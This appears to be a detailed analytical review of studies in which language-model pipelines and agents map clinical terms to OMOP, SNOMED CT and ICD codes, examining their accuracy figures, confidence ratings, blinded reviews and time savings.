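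Ahmed, Soby and colleagues faced this problem with laboratory terms at Montefiore, as they describe in *Automated OMOP Concept Mapping Using Multi-Agent Large Language Models*. Their pipeline uses Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, and has four stages. First, the model expands a label such as "Hgb-HospA" into a fuller description. An embedding search then retrieves the 20 closest OMOP concepts, and a program adds details about each, including its hierarchy neighbours, specimen type and units. Next, the model rates each candidate's likelihood as high, medium or low and gives a reason, and the pipeline drops those rated low. Finally, the model selects one of the remaining concepts.

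The output includes the model's justification, a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, and a list of alternative concepts. This is more useful to a reviewer than UTHealth's single answer because it shows which mappings are less certain and which other concepts might fit.

The ratings and reasons can still be misleading. In a worked example from the project's slides, Ahmed and colleagues give the pipeline the label "METANEPHRINES" (breakdown products of adrenaline and related hormones). The pipeline selects a test for metanephrines in urine, rates its confidence as high and calls the concept an exact match. But the label doesn't include a specimen, and laboratories also measure metanephrines in blood plasma. The pipeline's justification is that the concept and the label are both plural, with no reason given for choosing urine.

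The mapping may be correct, but nobody could tell from the label. A reviewer would need the units, the reference range or the specimen from the laboratory's records. The context supplied with the label identifies only the database field it came from. The output lists four alternatives by identifier only, so the reviewer would have to look up each one to see whether it was the plasma test. Under a rule that sent only low-confidence mappings to people, nobody would have reviewed this one.

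### What 48% agreement means

The team ran the pipeline on 100 laboratory terms that Montefiore staff had mapped by hand, including old labels, abbreviations and names used in only one department. The pipeline chose the same concept as the staff for 48 terms. For another 22, the staff's concept was among the four to seven candidates left after filtering, so the broader agreement rate was 70%.

The 70% estimates how often a reviewer who looked through the whole candidate list would find the concept that an earlier mapper had chosen, not how often the pipeline's answer was right. For the other 30 terms, that concept was not on the list, either because the search had missed it or because the model had rated it unlikely. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many terms fell into each group. That breakdown would help anyone trying to improve the system, since a better search would fix only the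 first problem.

Running the pipeline cost $5.05, or about five cents a term. At that price, 10,000 terms would cost around $500, so expert review would probably cost far more than the model.

Ahmed and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the pipeline is more accurate than manual mapping and string matching. They report no scores for string matching on the 100 terms, and agreement with the manual mappings can't show whether the pipeline or the manual mapping was right when the two differed.

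The 48% agreement limits how accurate the pipeline could have been. Suppose that each term has exactly one right answer and that a quarter of the old mappings were wrong, roughly the share that the UTHealth evaluators found completely wrong. The pipeline could then be right on at most 73 of the 100 terms: the 48 where it agreed with the old mapping and the 25 where the old mapping was wrong. The old mappings would be right on 75. For the pipeline to be more accurate, at least 27 of the old mappings would have to be wrong. That is possible, especially with labels this obscure. Both answers may also have been acceptable for some terms, which would raise the limit. Only a review of the individual mappings could show which set was more accurate.

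### Blind review of old and new mappings

Montefiore's review addresses the main weakness of the UTHealth test. Experts use a form in REDCap, a web application for collecting research data. For each disputed term, they see the original label, its source context and two concepts, one from the pipeline and one from the existing mappings, without being told which is which. They can judge whether each concept is correct and suggest another if neither is.

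This design guards against experts trusting or distrusting the machine too much. It also makes them compare two specific concepts, which may reveal a difference they could easily miss with a single suggestion. If one concept for metanephrines specifies urine and the other plasma, the reviewer will at least notice that the specimen type is in question.

The blinding may be imperfect. Experts who helped to build the old mappings could recognise their own choices, and a retired or oddly specific concept might reveal its source. Reviewers on the project also rated their confidence in the system's outputs. They would need to do that separately, after the blind comparison, so that the ratings didn't reveal which answers were the system's. A team could test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each mapping. If they did much better than chance, something other than the labels would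 have revealed the source.

Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the blind comparison "will establish" a better reference, but they do not appear to have published its results. Written results also seem to be unavailable for OHDSI's April 2026 contest, in which human mappers and AI systems worked on procedure and measurement codes from across Europe. The contest could be a cleaner test than either hospital study, because the codes were not already in OHDSI's vocabularies and people mapped them afresh. According to a post by aostropolets on OHDSI's forum, the organisers planned to discuss the results at a workgroup meeting in June.

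### Errors that both sides share

Under Montefiore's plan, experts review only the terms on which the pipeline and the old mapping differ, and the team assumes that the 48 agreed mappings are valid. Blinding doesn't help catch mistakes that appear in both, because no expert will review them.

Agreement between the pipeline and the earlier mapper is some evidence that a mapping is right, because two mappers who err independently will seldom pick the same wrong concept out of thousands. But their errors may not be independent, because both read the same label. If it leaves out the specimen, both may assume the usual one. If someone at Montefiore had wrongly guessed that "METANEPHRINES" meant the urine test, the pipeline's matching guess would have confirmed the error and put it into the new reference.

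Suppose the experts in the blind review prefer the pipeline's concept on 30 of the 52 disputed terms and the old one on the other 22, and are right every time. Counting the 48 agreed terms as correct, as Montefiore planned, gives the pipeline a score of 78% and the old mappings 70%. If six of the agreed mappings are wrong, the true scores are 72% and 64%. The shared errors don't change the pipeline's eight-point lead, but they make both sets of mappings look more accurate than they are. This matters when a team is deciding how many mappings it can safely accept without review. Under Montefiore's plan, the pipeline's score could not fall below 48%, even if all the agreed mappings were wrong.

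The wrong answers would also stay in the reference. A later agent that correctly chose the plasma test would lose a point, and a developer who tuned the agent to raise its score would train it to repeat the old mistake.

UTHealth's evaluators avoided this problem by scoring both mappings for every term, including any on which the agent and the experts agreed. They could therefore detect errors that the agent and the experts shared, but the study did not report blinding. The Montefiore study reported blinding, but its design could not detect shared errors.

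OHDSI's *The "Minds Meet Machines" (MMM) Initiative* describes the organization's October 2025 comparison of human teams and AI systems, which left a similar gap. Participants built concept sets, the lists of concepts that define a condition in a study, rather than mapping individual terms. Clinical experts then judged only the concepts on which at least one team or system differed from the rest, without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed them. A wrong inclusion would escape review only if every team and system made it, which is less likely than two mappers agreeing on an error. But a concept that all of them overlooked would never reach the experts, and every participant's list would look more complete than it was.

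Checking the agreed mappings would take little time in a test of Montefiore's size. Even mapping the 48 agreed terms from scratch would take one person about half an hour to an hour at the speeds of the three experts in the Jackalope Plus comparison. A larger project could check a random sample of its agreed mappings and all those that matter most to its studies.

The form would need a small change to keep this review blind. Reviewers who saw the same concept twice, or only one concept, would know that the agent and the old mapping agreed, and would probably approve the concept. The team could instead pair each agreed concept with a close alternative from the pipeline's candidate list, so that agreed and disputed terms look alike. For "METANEPHRINES", the reviewer would see the urine test next to the plasma test and would have to find out which specimen the laboratory used.

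## Using model confidence to request review: the ICD-10-CM to SNOMED CT classifier

A language model can help check mappings that are already in use. *LLMs can support automated mapping of ICD to SNOMED concepts* (Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie, 2026) describes a classifier that checks OHDSI's existing mappings from ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, to SNOMED CT, but doesn't propose new concepts. The model compares each source term with its current target, labels the relationship between them and assigns a confidence level. It reassesses the mapping if its confidence is low or moderate.

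There are five labels. "Equal" means the two terms describe the same condition, and "incorrect" means they describe different ones. "Uphill" targets are too general, "downhill" targets are too specific, and "up&downhill" targets are both. For example, the mapping from "Epileptic spasms, intractable" to "Refractory infantile spasms" is downhill because it adds an age group. A team may accept an uphill mapping but will always want to replace an incorrect one.

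### The six steps

1. **Retrieval.** A program fetches the SNOMED CT targets for each ICD-10-CM code, with their synonyms, from the OMOP vocabulary.
2. **Name clean-up.** GPT-4o removes words such as "unspecified" and "other", and phrases such as "without status epilepticus". It keeps the body site, severity and cause. The pipeline also changes most uses of "and" to "or", because "and" in an ICD name usually means "and/or".
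3. **Text match.** A program compares the words in the two names, ignoring their order, minor words and hyphens. If they match, it labels the mapping equal with high confidence and doesn't call the model.
4. **Classification.** OpenAI's o3 gives every other mapping one of the five labels and a confidence of high, moderate or low. A high-confidence label is final.
5. **Challenge and tie-break.** For low or moderate confidence, a second call shows o3 its earlier label and tells it to reconsider carefully. If the label changes, a third call repeats the original prompt and the majority wins.
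6. **Separation.** Some codes have several possible targets. If their labels conflict, the pipeline puts the code on a list for manual review, unless one of the targets is equal.

GPT-4o and o3 are both much older than the models available in December 2026, which might make fewer mistakes.

Cleaning up names can introduce errors that the confidence rule will not catch. In ICD, "other" usually means the forms of a disease that have no code of their own, so removing the word can broaden a name's meaning. OHDSI's Ariadne cleans names in a similar way, and its disputed match for "Other forms of angina pectoris" came from matching text after clean-up. The classifier would label a match like that as equal with high confidence, so it would not be sent to o3.

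When the model reports low confidence in a mapping, the pipeline sends the mapping back to the same model, and a person decides only if three calls produce three different labels. In one published example, o3 labelled the mapping from "Mild cognitive impairment of uncertain or unknown etiology" to "Minimal cognitive impairment" as "equal" with moderate confidence. It gave the same label with the same confidence when challenged, and the pipeline accepted the mapping without human review.

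### Decision tags

The classifier attaches a tag to each result to show how it reached the decision:

| Tag | How the pipeline reached the decision |
|---|---|
| text_match | The words matched, with no call to o3 |
| LLM | One call to o3 |
| LLM (cached) | Reused an earlier result for the same pair of names |
| LLM (validated) | The second call agreed with the first |
| LLM (tiebreak) | Majority vote of three calls |
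| needs_review | All three calls differed, so a person must decide |
| skipped | The code already had another target labelled equal |

The word "validated" is misleading because many readers will assume an expert has approved the mapping. "Skipped" also matters because one mistaken "equal" stops the classifier from examining the code's remaining targets.

The tags are still useful because a team could sample each route separately and check, for instance, whether text matches are more reliable than tie-breaks. Dymshyts and colleagues don't report how many mappings received each tag or how many errors each route produced, so readers can't tell from their results whether high-confidence labels were more accurate than the rest.

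### The test on 715 psychiatric mappings

Dymshyts and colleagues ran the classifier on 715 mappings from the ICD-10-CM chapter on mental and behavioural disorders, where each code had a single target. A medical professional then reviewed all the pairs. The published results were:

| Result | Mappings | Share of 715 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 510 | 71.3% |
| Uphill | 154 | 21.5% |
| Downhill | 45 | 6.3% |
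| Up&downhill | 4 | 0.6% |
| Incorrect | 7 | 1.0% |
| Flagged for manual review | 6 | 0.8% |

These figures don't add up. The five labels total 720, and the six flagged mappings bring that to 726. The equal, uphill, downhill and flagged mappings alone total 715, so the other 11 may have been counted twice, though this could be a coincidence. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main finding that about seven in ten of the mappings are equal.

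The reported automation rate of 97.6% is a bigger problem. Dymshyts and colleagues explain it by saying that only six mappings needed manual review, but six flags would give a rate of 99.2%:

(715 − 6) / 715 = 99.2%

(715 − 17) / 715 = 97.6%

The reviewer corrected 17 labels, so the 97.6% may be the share of labels the reviewer left unchanged, which is a measure of accuracy. But the up&downhill, incorrect and flagged mappings also total 17, so this explanation is uncertain.

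However the 97.6% is interpreted, few of the errors were in flagged mappings. At most six of the 17 corrections could have been to flagged mappings, so at least 11 wrong labels had passed the confidence rule. All 17 may have passed, because a flagged mapping has no majority label to correct. The classifier therefore mislabeled between 1.6% and 2.4% of the 709 mappings it settled by itself.

That error rate is low, and a team with thousands of unchecked mappings could reasonably use the classifier to look for bad ones. But a reviewer who saw only the six flagged mappings would have missed most of the known mistakes. There may also be unknown mistakes, because the actual reviewer seems to have started from the model's labels and could have accepted some wrong ones. Dymshyts and colleagues have not yet measured how much the mismatched mappings affect which patients studies select.

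### Why substance-use terms were hard

All 17 corrections concerned substance use. The model confused "harmful use", "abuse" and "disorder related to use", which is understandable because the vocabularies don't use these words consistently either.

SNOMED International's *Substance use/misuse/abuse* (2018), a request for clinical advice, describes the problem in SNOMED CT. For substances in general, "misuse" and "abuse" were synonyms for one concept. For cocaine, cannabis and amphetamines, they were separate concepts, with abuse classed as a disorder and misuse as a finding. Jane Millar, who wrote the request, had consulted a British addiction specialist who used "misuse" for both harmful use and dependence. Patients with those two conditions follow different treatment pathways, so a study of addiction treatment might need to distinguish between the conditions.

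Names in SNOMED CT also vary from one drug to the next. A code list from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) includes "Cocaine abuse", "Harmful use of ketamine" and "Harmful pattern of use of nicotine". According to CISMeF's catalogue entry *Harmful pattern of use of unknown or unspecified psychoactive substance*, ICD-11 treats "drug abuse" as a synonym of "harmful pattern of use". A reputable source therefore supports treating the two as equal, as a model might, even if the reviewer disagrees.

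ICD-10-CM repeats the same few categories for alcohol, opioids, cannabis and other substances. If a model mislabels a category for one substance, it can make the same mistake for the others, quite possibly with high confidence every time. This probably explains the cluster, although Dymshyts and colleagues don't report the model's confidence in the 17 labels.

The published prompts include a rule that "kidney" and "renal" mean the same thing, but no rule for abuse and harmful use. Adding one would be easy. *Introducing the LLM mapping classificator*, the forum post that announced the tool, explains that users can adapt it to other vocabularies by changing the clean-up and classification prompts. But someone would first have to decide what the rule should be, which may depend on the study.

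### G12.1: a final label that contradicts the votes

Dymshyts and colleagues also published 16 rows of full output for neurological codes. One is for G12.1, "Other inherited spinal muscular atrophy", which maps to the SNOMED CT concept "Spinal muscular atrophy". The row records these decisions:

| Stage | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First call | Uphill | Moderate |
| Challenge | Equal | Moderate |
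| Tie-break | Uphill | High |
| Final result | Equal | High |

Two of the three votes were for uphill, so the final label should be uphill under the pipeline's rule. The other three tie-breaks in the published rows follow the majority. The cause could be a software fault, a later edit or a copying error, and nothing in the row shows which.

The label matters because an equal mapping stays in use, while an uphill one becomes a candidate for replacement. "Equal" can be justified because spinal muscular atrophy is normally inherited, so the target loses little by omitting "inherited". But ICD-10-CM has a separate code for the infantile form, type I, which "Other" excludes and the SNOMED CT target includes, and this supports "uphill". GPT-4o had removed "Other" before o3 compared the names, so o3's comparison couldn't reflect that exclusion.

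A reader can find all of this only because the row keeps the original name, the cleaned name and every vote. If the row contained only "equal, high, LLM (tiebreak)", it would look like any other result. A short program with no medical knowledge could recalculate the majority for every tie-break and list the contradictions. The record is less helpful for deciding which label is right, because the prompt asked o3 for a label and a confidence level but no reasons. The record also has no time-stamped change history to show whether someone edited the label.

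### Repeated runs and models that check models

Dymshyts and colleagues ran the model several times on the same subset of mappings and got consistent results, which they describe as confirming reproducibility. The neurological rows suggest this consistency has limits. The first call and the tie-break use the same prompt, yet gave different labels in three of the four tie-breaks. These were hard cases by definition, so the model may well be consistent on most mappings. The classifier also saves its answers, and Dymshyts and colleagues don't mention whether they turned this off for the repeat runs. If it was left on, the runs would have agreed automatically.

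Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the labels were right. Suppose that a model is wrong 10% of the time. If its mistakes were independent from one run to the next, a majority vote of three runs would be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the model makes the same mistakes in every run, the vote will still be wrong 10% of the time. A model that treats "abuse" and "harmful use" as the same in one run will probably do so in the others.

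This happened in an experiment with radiology reports. In *Automated identification of incidental hepatic steatosis on Emergency Department imaging*, Vong, Rizer and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o ten times on 200 reports to look for fatty liver. The runs agreed almost perfectly, and 98.8% of the answers were correct. The 25 wrong answers came from just three reports. GPT-4o got two of these wrong in all ten runs, so a majority vote would not have corrected them, and it got the third wrong in five runs. It gave the top confidence rating when it was wrong.

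*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for coding medical visits that takes a majority vote to make its output more repeatable. Repeatability is useful in a billing system, but it is a different goal from finding errors.

A separate check can do more than repeat the first if it uses new information. Severance Hospital's *Evaluating the Quality of SNOMED CT / ICD-10 Mapping with Large-Language Models* describes a pipeline that first tests each pair of codes against the official map between the two vocabularies. It then gives GPT-4 only the ICD-10 options that are valid for the concept, and a second GPT-4 review follows. The official map provides evidence from outside the model, which o3 lacks when it reconsiders its own label.

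There is also some direct evidence that models can screen mappings. In *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2025), a model and a physician separately accepted or rejected proposed links between ICD-10 codes and two research vocabularies, and agreed on 91% of the entries in one test. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) also favours a verification step. It found that most near misses were in the last two levels of the ICD-10-CM hierarchy, where neighbouring codes differ only in detail.

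Using a different model as the checker should help if the two make different mistakes, but models can agree on an answer for different reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions and found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, while the medical concepts they cited in support overlapped by only 9%. The experiment measured the models' reasoning rather than their accuracy, so the shared answers may still have been right.

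### How well stated confidence predicts error

The classifier's three confidence levels worked reasonably well when another model used them in a related task. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a model judged whether trial reports contained the required information and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Its high-confidence answers were far more reliable than its medium ones, but it rated 91% of its answers high and none low. The 805,000 high-confidence answers were 92% accurate, so reviewing only the medium-confidence answers would have missed about 64,000 errors.

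Numerical ratings have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and found an average confidence of 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for incorrect ones. Models can also be overconfident without stating a number. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, some of the 33 models chose a code even when the text was unintelligible.

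Good average calibration can hide a group of cases where confidence is badly wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, measured the calibration of a model that selects the underlying cause of death from coded death certificates, using its internal probabilities rather than a stated rating. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points, but the gap in the worst confidence band was 31 points. A standard correction reduced the average gap to 1.1 points but raised the worst to 42. Confidence could be similarly wrong for substance-use terms in a classifier that is otherwise dependable.

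*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human review a confidence rule saves. GPT-5-mini went through the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided whether each change of drugs started a new line of therapy. Like terminology mapping, this task requires applying written definitions to ambiguous records. Clinicians had already decided every case, so the team could simulate different orders of review and see how soon the share of patients with an undetected error fell to 5%.

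| Which patients clinicians review first | Share reviewed to reach 5% error |
|---|---|
| Random order | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (an ideal benchmark) | 29.8% |

Stated confidence was clearly better than chance. It was still a weak guide, because the model gave 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10. The better method ignored the model's rating and estimated the chance of an error from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions:

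p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide cases of that type. The starting estimate counts as much as four checked decisions, so it matters less as n grows.

The same formula could work for mappings. Suppose that a team starts with an error estimate of 10% for every group of codes. A reviewer checks ten substance-use labels and overturns four, then checks ten labels for mood disorders and overturns none. The estimates become:

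Substance use: (4 + 0.4) / 14 = 31%

Mood disorders: (0 + 0.4) / 14 = 3%

The reviewer would then check the remaining substance-use labels first, however confident the model was about them. This works only if the groups are chosen sensibly and people check some labels in each group, including those the model rates as high confidence. Oni and colleagues' result also comes from a simulation on a single set of patients. Dymshyts and colleagues could test the method on mappings without new review, because a medical professional has already checked all 715 pairs.

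## Experts working with and without an agent: the Seoul experiment

Much of the evidence on review rules comes from tests without live reviewers. The ALIGN team assumed that people would map every deferred term correctly, and the myeloma study simulated its reviews from decisions that clinicians had already made. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had three health information managers at Seoul National University Hospital map the same 2,261 pieces of clinical text twice. In September 2024 they searched SNOMED CT without the agent, and in February 2025 they worked from the agent's list of 20 candidates. The team also scored the agent's lists without the mappers' involvement.

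Doctors had typed the texts, in Korean, English or a mixture, to explain why a patient counted as a complex case. Half of the texts had no more than two words. The mappers saw each text with its category (such as "symptom" or "medication") and the doctor's department, but not the rest of the patient's record. About half (1,107) needed one SNOMED CT concept, and the other 1,154 needed two to 11.

A separate panel of three health information managers set the reference mappings. They chose concepts independently, agreed on an answer for each text, and then reviewed every text again with a physician. If SNOMED CT had no exact concept, the panel used the nearest broader one, so every text had at least one right answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent or the mappers would have left a term like "oozing" unmapped. The panel and the mappers also followed the same hospital's mapping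 guidance and may have shared some mistakes, so Lee and colleagues treat the accuracy figures as upper estimates.

### From "ESKD on NIPD" to 20 candidates

The agent prepares its list in three stages, which Lee and colleagues illustrate with the text "ESKD on NIPD":

1. **Translation.** GPT-4 Turbo translates Korean into English. This text is already in English, so it stays as it is.
2. **Abbreviations.** The model expands abbreviations, using the category, the department and, if necessary, a web search. "ESKD" is end-stage kidney disease. "NIPD" is ambiguous. In kidney care it means nightly intermittent peritoneal dialysis, which *Selection of modalities, prescription, and technical issues in children on peritoneal dialysis* describes as several short cycles overnight with no fluid left in the abdomen by day. In genetics it means non-invasive prenatal diagnosis, the subject of a review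 by Hanson, Paternoster and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invasive prenatal diagnosis (NIPD)*. The category here was "test", which fits the prenatal meaning better, so the best clues are the department and the kidney disease in the same phrase.
3. **Retrieval.** An embedding model, MedCPT, compares the expanded text with the concepts in SNOMED CT and lists the 20 closest. The panel had chosen two concepts for this text, and they came first and fifth on the list.

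GPT-4 Turbo does not rank the candidates. In the UTHealth and Montefiore systems a language model makes the final choice, but in Seoul the "agent-only" result is the top item in a search list. The list of 20 candidates included at least one reference concept for 91.9% of the texts, but ranked one first for only 70.1%. A model that chose well from the list could therefore have done much better than the agent did. GPT-4 Turbo is also much older than the models available in December 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes with translations and abbreviations.

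### Hit rate, recall and R-precision

Lee and colleagues compared each answer with the reference in several ways. They ordered the agent's concepts by rank on the list and each person's concepts by when the person entered them.

- **Hit rate at k** is the share of texts for which at least one of the first k concepts is in the reference.
- **Recall at k** is the share of a text's reference concepts that appear among the first k, averaged over all texts.
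- **R-precision** sets the cutoff at g, the number of reference concepts for that text, and is also averaged:

R-precision = (reference concepts among the first g answers) / g

The table applies these measures to "ESKD on NIPD", for which g is 2. It compares the agent's list with that of a hypothetical mapper whose only entry is one of the two reference concepts.

| "ESKD on NIPD" | Agent's list | Mapper who enters one concept |
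|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall at 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| R-precision | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The mapper gets a perfect hit rate despite leaving out either the kidney disease or the dialysis. If the dialysis is missing, a study of dialysis patients could miss this person. Recall falls when a concept is left out, but it favours long lists, because the agent always has five attempts and a person may enter only one concept. R-precision is the fairest of the three for comparing the agent with people, because a perfect answer scores 1 on every text and guesses beyond the first g don't add to the score.

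### A small gain in accuracy, mostly from one mapper

These are the averages for the three conditions:

| | Agent alone | People alone | People with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at 1 | 0.701 | 0.837 | 0.868 |
| Hit rate at 5 | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.900 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.734 | 0.642 | 0.686 |
| R-precision | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.674 |

With the agent's help, the mappers' first choice was right for about three more texts in every hundred, or about 70 more per mapper over the whole set. The gain is statistically significant but varied a lot between mappers. Mapper C's R-precision rose from 0.623 to 0.727 and mapper B's from 0.637 to 0.670, while mapper A's fell slightly, from 0.636 to 0.625. Mapper C accounts for more than 80% of the net gain. Three different mappers could easily have gained more or nothing, and the team's narrow confidence intervals mostly reflect the large number of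 texts.

The order of the two sessions is another problem, because all three mappers worked unaided first and had seen every text before they used the agent. The four-month gap makes it unlikely that they remembered many individual answers, and nobody had shown them the reference. But they had also had a month of practice on this kind of text, and practice alone could plausibly produce a gain of three points. Having some mappers start with the agent would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of the agent.

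The benefit also depended on the type of text. R-precision rose most for medical history, from 0.561 to 0.672, and fell slightly for advanced treatments, where the agent's own R-precision was lowest. All the texts came from one form at one hospital, so the pattern might differ for other kinds of record.

### Correct proposals that the mappers passed over

About 79% of the concepts the assisted mappers entered were on the agent's list, and the mappers found the other 21% themselves in the SNOMED CT Browser. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the mappers made their own decisions. That seems right, and some searching was unavoidable because 1,040 of the 4,264 reference concepts were missing from the lists. But the team doesn't report how many of the concepts the mappers found in the Browser were correct.

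The mappers also left out many correct concepts that the agent had proposed. The agent's top five had a recall of 0.734, compared with 0.686 for the assisted mappers. This comparison is a little unfair to the mappers, because fewer than a quarter of the agent's top-five candidates were in the reference and a person can't just enter all five. But the mappers also entered too few concepts. The reference averages 1.9 concepts per text, while mappers A and B entered between 1.1 and 1.2, even though they were instructed to select every concept that applied and the form had room for six. Mapper A entered 2,634 concepts, so even if all of them had been correct, more than a third of the reference would still have been missing.

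The agent's first candidate provides more direct evidence. It was in the reference for 70% of the texts but made up only 43% of mapper A's selections, 43% of mapper B's and 35% of mapper C's. If these are shares of all the concepts each mapper entered, mappers A and B chose the first candidate for about half of the texts and mapper C for 57%, so each passed over a correct first candidate for at least 13% of the texts. If they are shares of texts, the mappers passed over correct first candidates even more often. In some of these cases, the mapper will have entered a different concept that was also in the reference.

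Entering more concepts also meant entering more that were not in the reference. Based on the precision figures, about 2,870 of mapper C's 3,723 concepts were in the reference and 850 were not, compared with about 2,300 and 250 for mapper B. Some of mapper C's 850 may be reasonable alternatives, but in a hospital database any wrong ones would add patients to studies where they don't belong.

The agent seems to need human help least on texts with several concepts. On these, its R-precision was 0.492, about the same as the assisted mappers' 0.486 and better than the unaided mappers' 0.442. When a text had only one concept, the assisted mappers were clearly better at picking the right one, with 0.870 against the agent's 0.753. People were worse than the agent's list at including second and third concepts, so software could ask the mapper to account for each part of a phrase before moving on.

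### Why the mappers agreed less

The agent made the mappers much less consistent with one another. Their average Jaccard index, which measures how much two people's sets of concepts overlap, fell from 0.915 without the agent to 0.639 with it. Lee and colleagues explain that the list showed the mappers a larger number of valid concepts, so they could choose differently and still be correct.

Agreement also fell, from 0.969 to 0.836, on the texts for which the panel accepted only one concept, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. When two mappers choose different single concepts for such a text, at most one can match the reference. The panel may have overlooked some valid alternatives, but the team gives no evidence of how often this happened.

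A simpler explanation is that the mappers entered different numbers of concepts. If one person enters the right concept and another enters the same one plus an extra, the index is only 1/2. Mapper C entered 3,723 concepts and mapper B entered 2,540, so across all the texts together their overlap could not have exceeded 68%, even if C had chosen everything that B chose. Mappers A and B entered similar numbers, so their agreement would better show whether the list led people to different choices, but Lee and colleagues report only the average of the three pairs.

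On texts with one concept, R-precision rose from 0.830 to 0.870 while agreement fell, so the lower agreement doesn't mean that the mappings got worse. Unaided mappers had an overlap of 0.969 on these texts but found the reference concept for only 84% of them, which makes their high agreement less reassuring than it looks. On about one text in eight, two mappers must have missed the reference in the same way, either by entering the same other concept or by both entering nothing. The mappers' shared guidance may be why they agreed so much more often than the two rheumatologists in Salford, who gave identical codes on 73% of lines.

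A fall in consistency can still cause trouble when several people divide a hospital's terms among themselves, because the concept assigned to a patient may depend on who mapped the term. But consistency doesn't always fall. In *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists corrected a language model's draft summaries of cancer reports, then redid 196 cases without the draft. Their agreement didn't change in 72 of the 93 comparisons, and the average difference in kappa was only 0.015. They filled in fixed categories from a single draft answer, which left much less room for different choices than 20 candidates and six empty slots.

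### Time saved by assistance

The three mappers took an average of 59.2 hours without the agent and 27.3 hours with it, a saving of 53.9%. The 27.3 hours include about seven hours of processing by the agent, which nobody needs to watch. The mappers' own time fell by about two-thirds, from 1.57 to 0.53 minutes per text. The saving was largest for symptoms (65%) and smallest for advanced treatments (36%), where the agent's R-precision was lowest.

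The software timed the assisted session, but the mappers reported their own times for the unaided one. People often misjudge how long they have worked, and practice probably made the second session faster. Still, the saving would disappear only if the unaided session had taken less than half the time the mappers reported. They very likely saved time, though perhaps less than 54%.

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, avoided both problems. Fifteen coders in Norway and Sweden assigned ICD-10 codes to ten long and ten short discharge summaries. One group had suggestions from a program called Easy-ICD for the long summaries and the other group for the short ones, and software recorded the times. The suggestions cut the median time by 46% on the long summaries but saved no significant time on the short ones.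 Accuracy was 67% with suggestions and 62% without on the long summaries, and 70% and 60% on the short ones, but neither difference was significant.

Despite the Scandinavian result, an agent could plausibly save a lot of time on texts of two words. The Seoul mappers had almost nothing to read but had to search more than 368,000 concepts, and terminology mapping usually resembles their task. In the Scandinavian study, most of the work was reading, and Easy-ICD covered only 415 codes for digestive diseases, which an experienced coder may largely know by heart.

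Time saved is a poor guide to the quality of the suggestions. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 13-week trial at a hospital in Taiwan in which ten certified coders rotated at random between manual coding and three models. The coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries and were faster with every model, even an older neural network whose own codes had an F1 score of only 0.22 on the trial's records. They saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, which scored 0.53, although BioMistral was the most accurate at 0.75. Practice may also have contributed to the time saved. The share of summaries that coders completed with a model rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so most of the manual ones came from the early weeks.

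Comparisons of mapping tools are often less careful than these trials. *ArcMAP* (Cronin, Wiper and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for British hospital data that uses an embedding model and selects the model's best match by default. One informatician got through an average of 64.6 laboratory terms per half-hour with ArcMAP and 31.7 with a spreadsheet. Without the terms that the informatician marked as not needing a mapping, the ArcMAP average falls to about 52. The informatician could also skip hard terms when using ArcMAP, and skipped 532 over the ten sessions, 220 of them in one session. The spreadsheet sessions used terms that already had a mapping, so the two sets of terms may have differed in difficulty. ArcMAP probably saves time, but this test can't establish that it doubles a mapper's speed.

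Published figures for the time saved by Kakao Healthcare's mapping tool differ. Park and colleagues report a 76% reduction in time per term, based on a team's records from before and after it adopted the tool. SNOMED International's summary of the tool gives a reduction of 47%. Anyone planning a project's staffing from such figures would be wise to run a short timed trial first, using a sample of the terms they need to map.

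### Dividing ICD coding between people and AI

An earlier study, *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared more than one way of sharing hospital coding between people and AI. Its system, CliniCoCo, assigns ICD-10 codes to Chinese hospital records using neural networks that predate today's mapping agents. Coders labelled a selection of records for training, their labelled examples helped the model make predictions, and they made the final decisions on each new record.

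Much of the possible saving was in labelling. The system could take rough labels from diagnoses doctors had already entered, so people needed to hand-label only some of the records. With 1,500 hand-labelled admissions, the model had an F1 score of 0.829, and another 1,500 would have raised it by only 0.014. A team adapting a mapping model to local terms could run a similar check to decide when more expert labels are no longer worth the effort.

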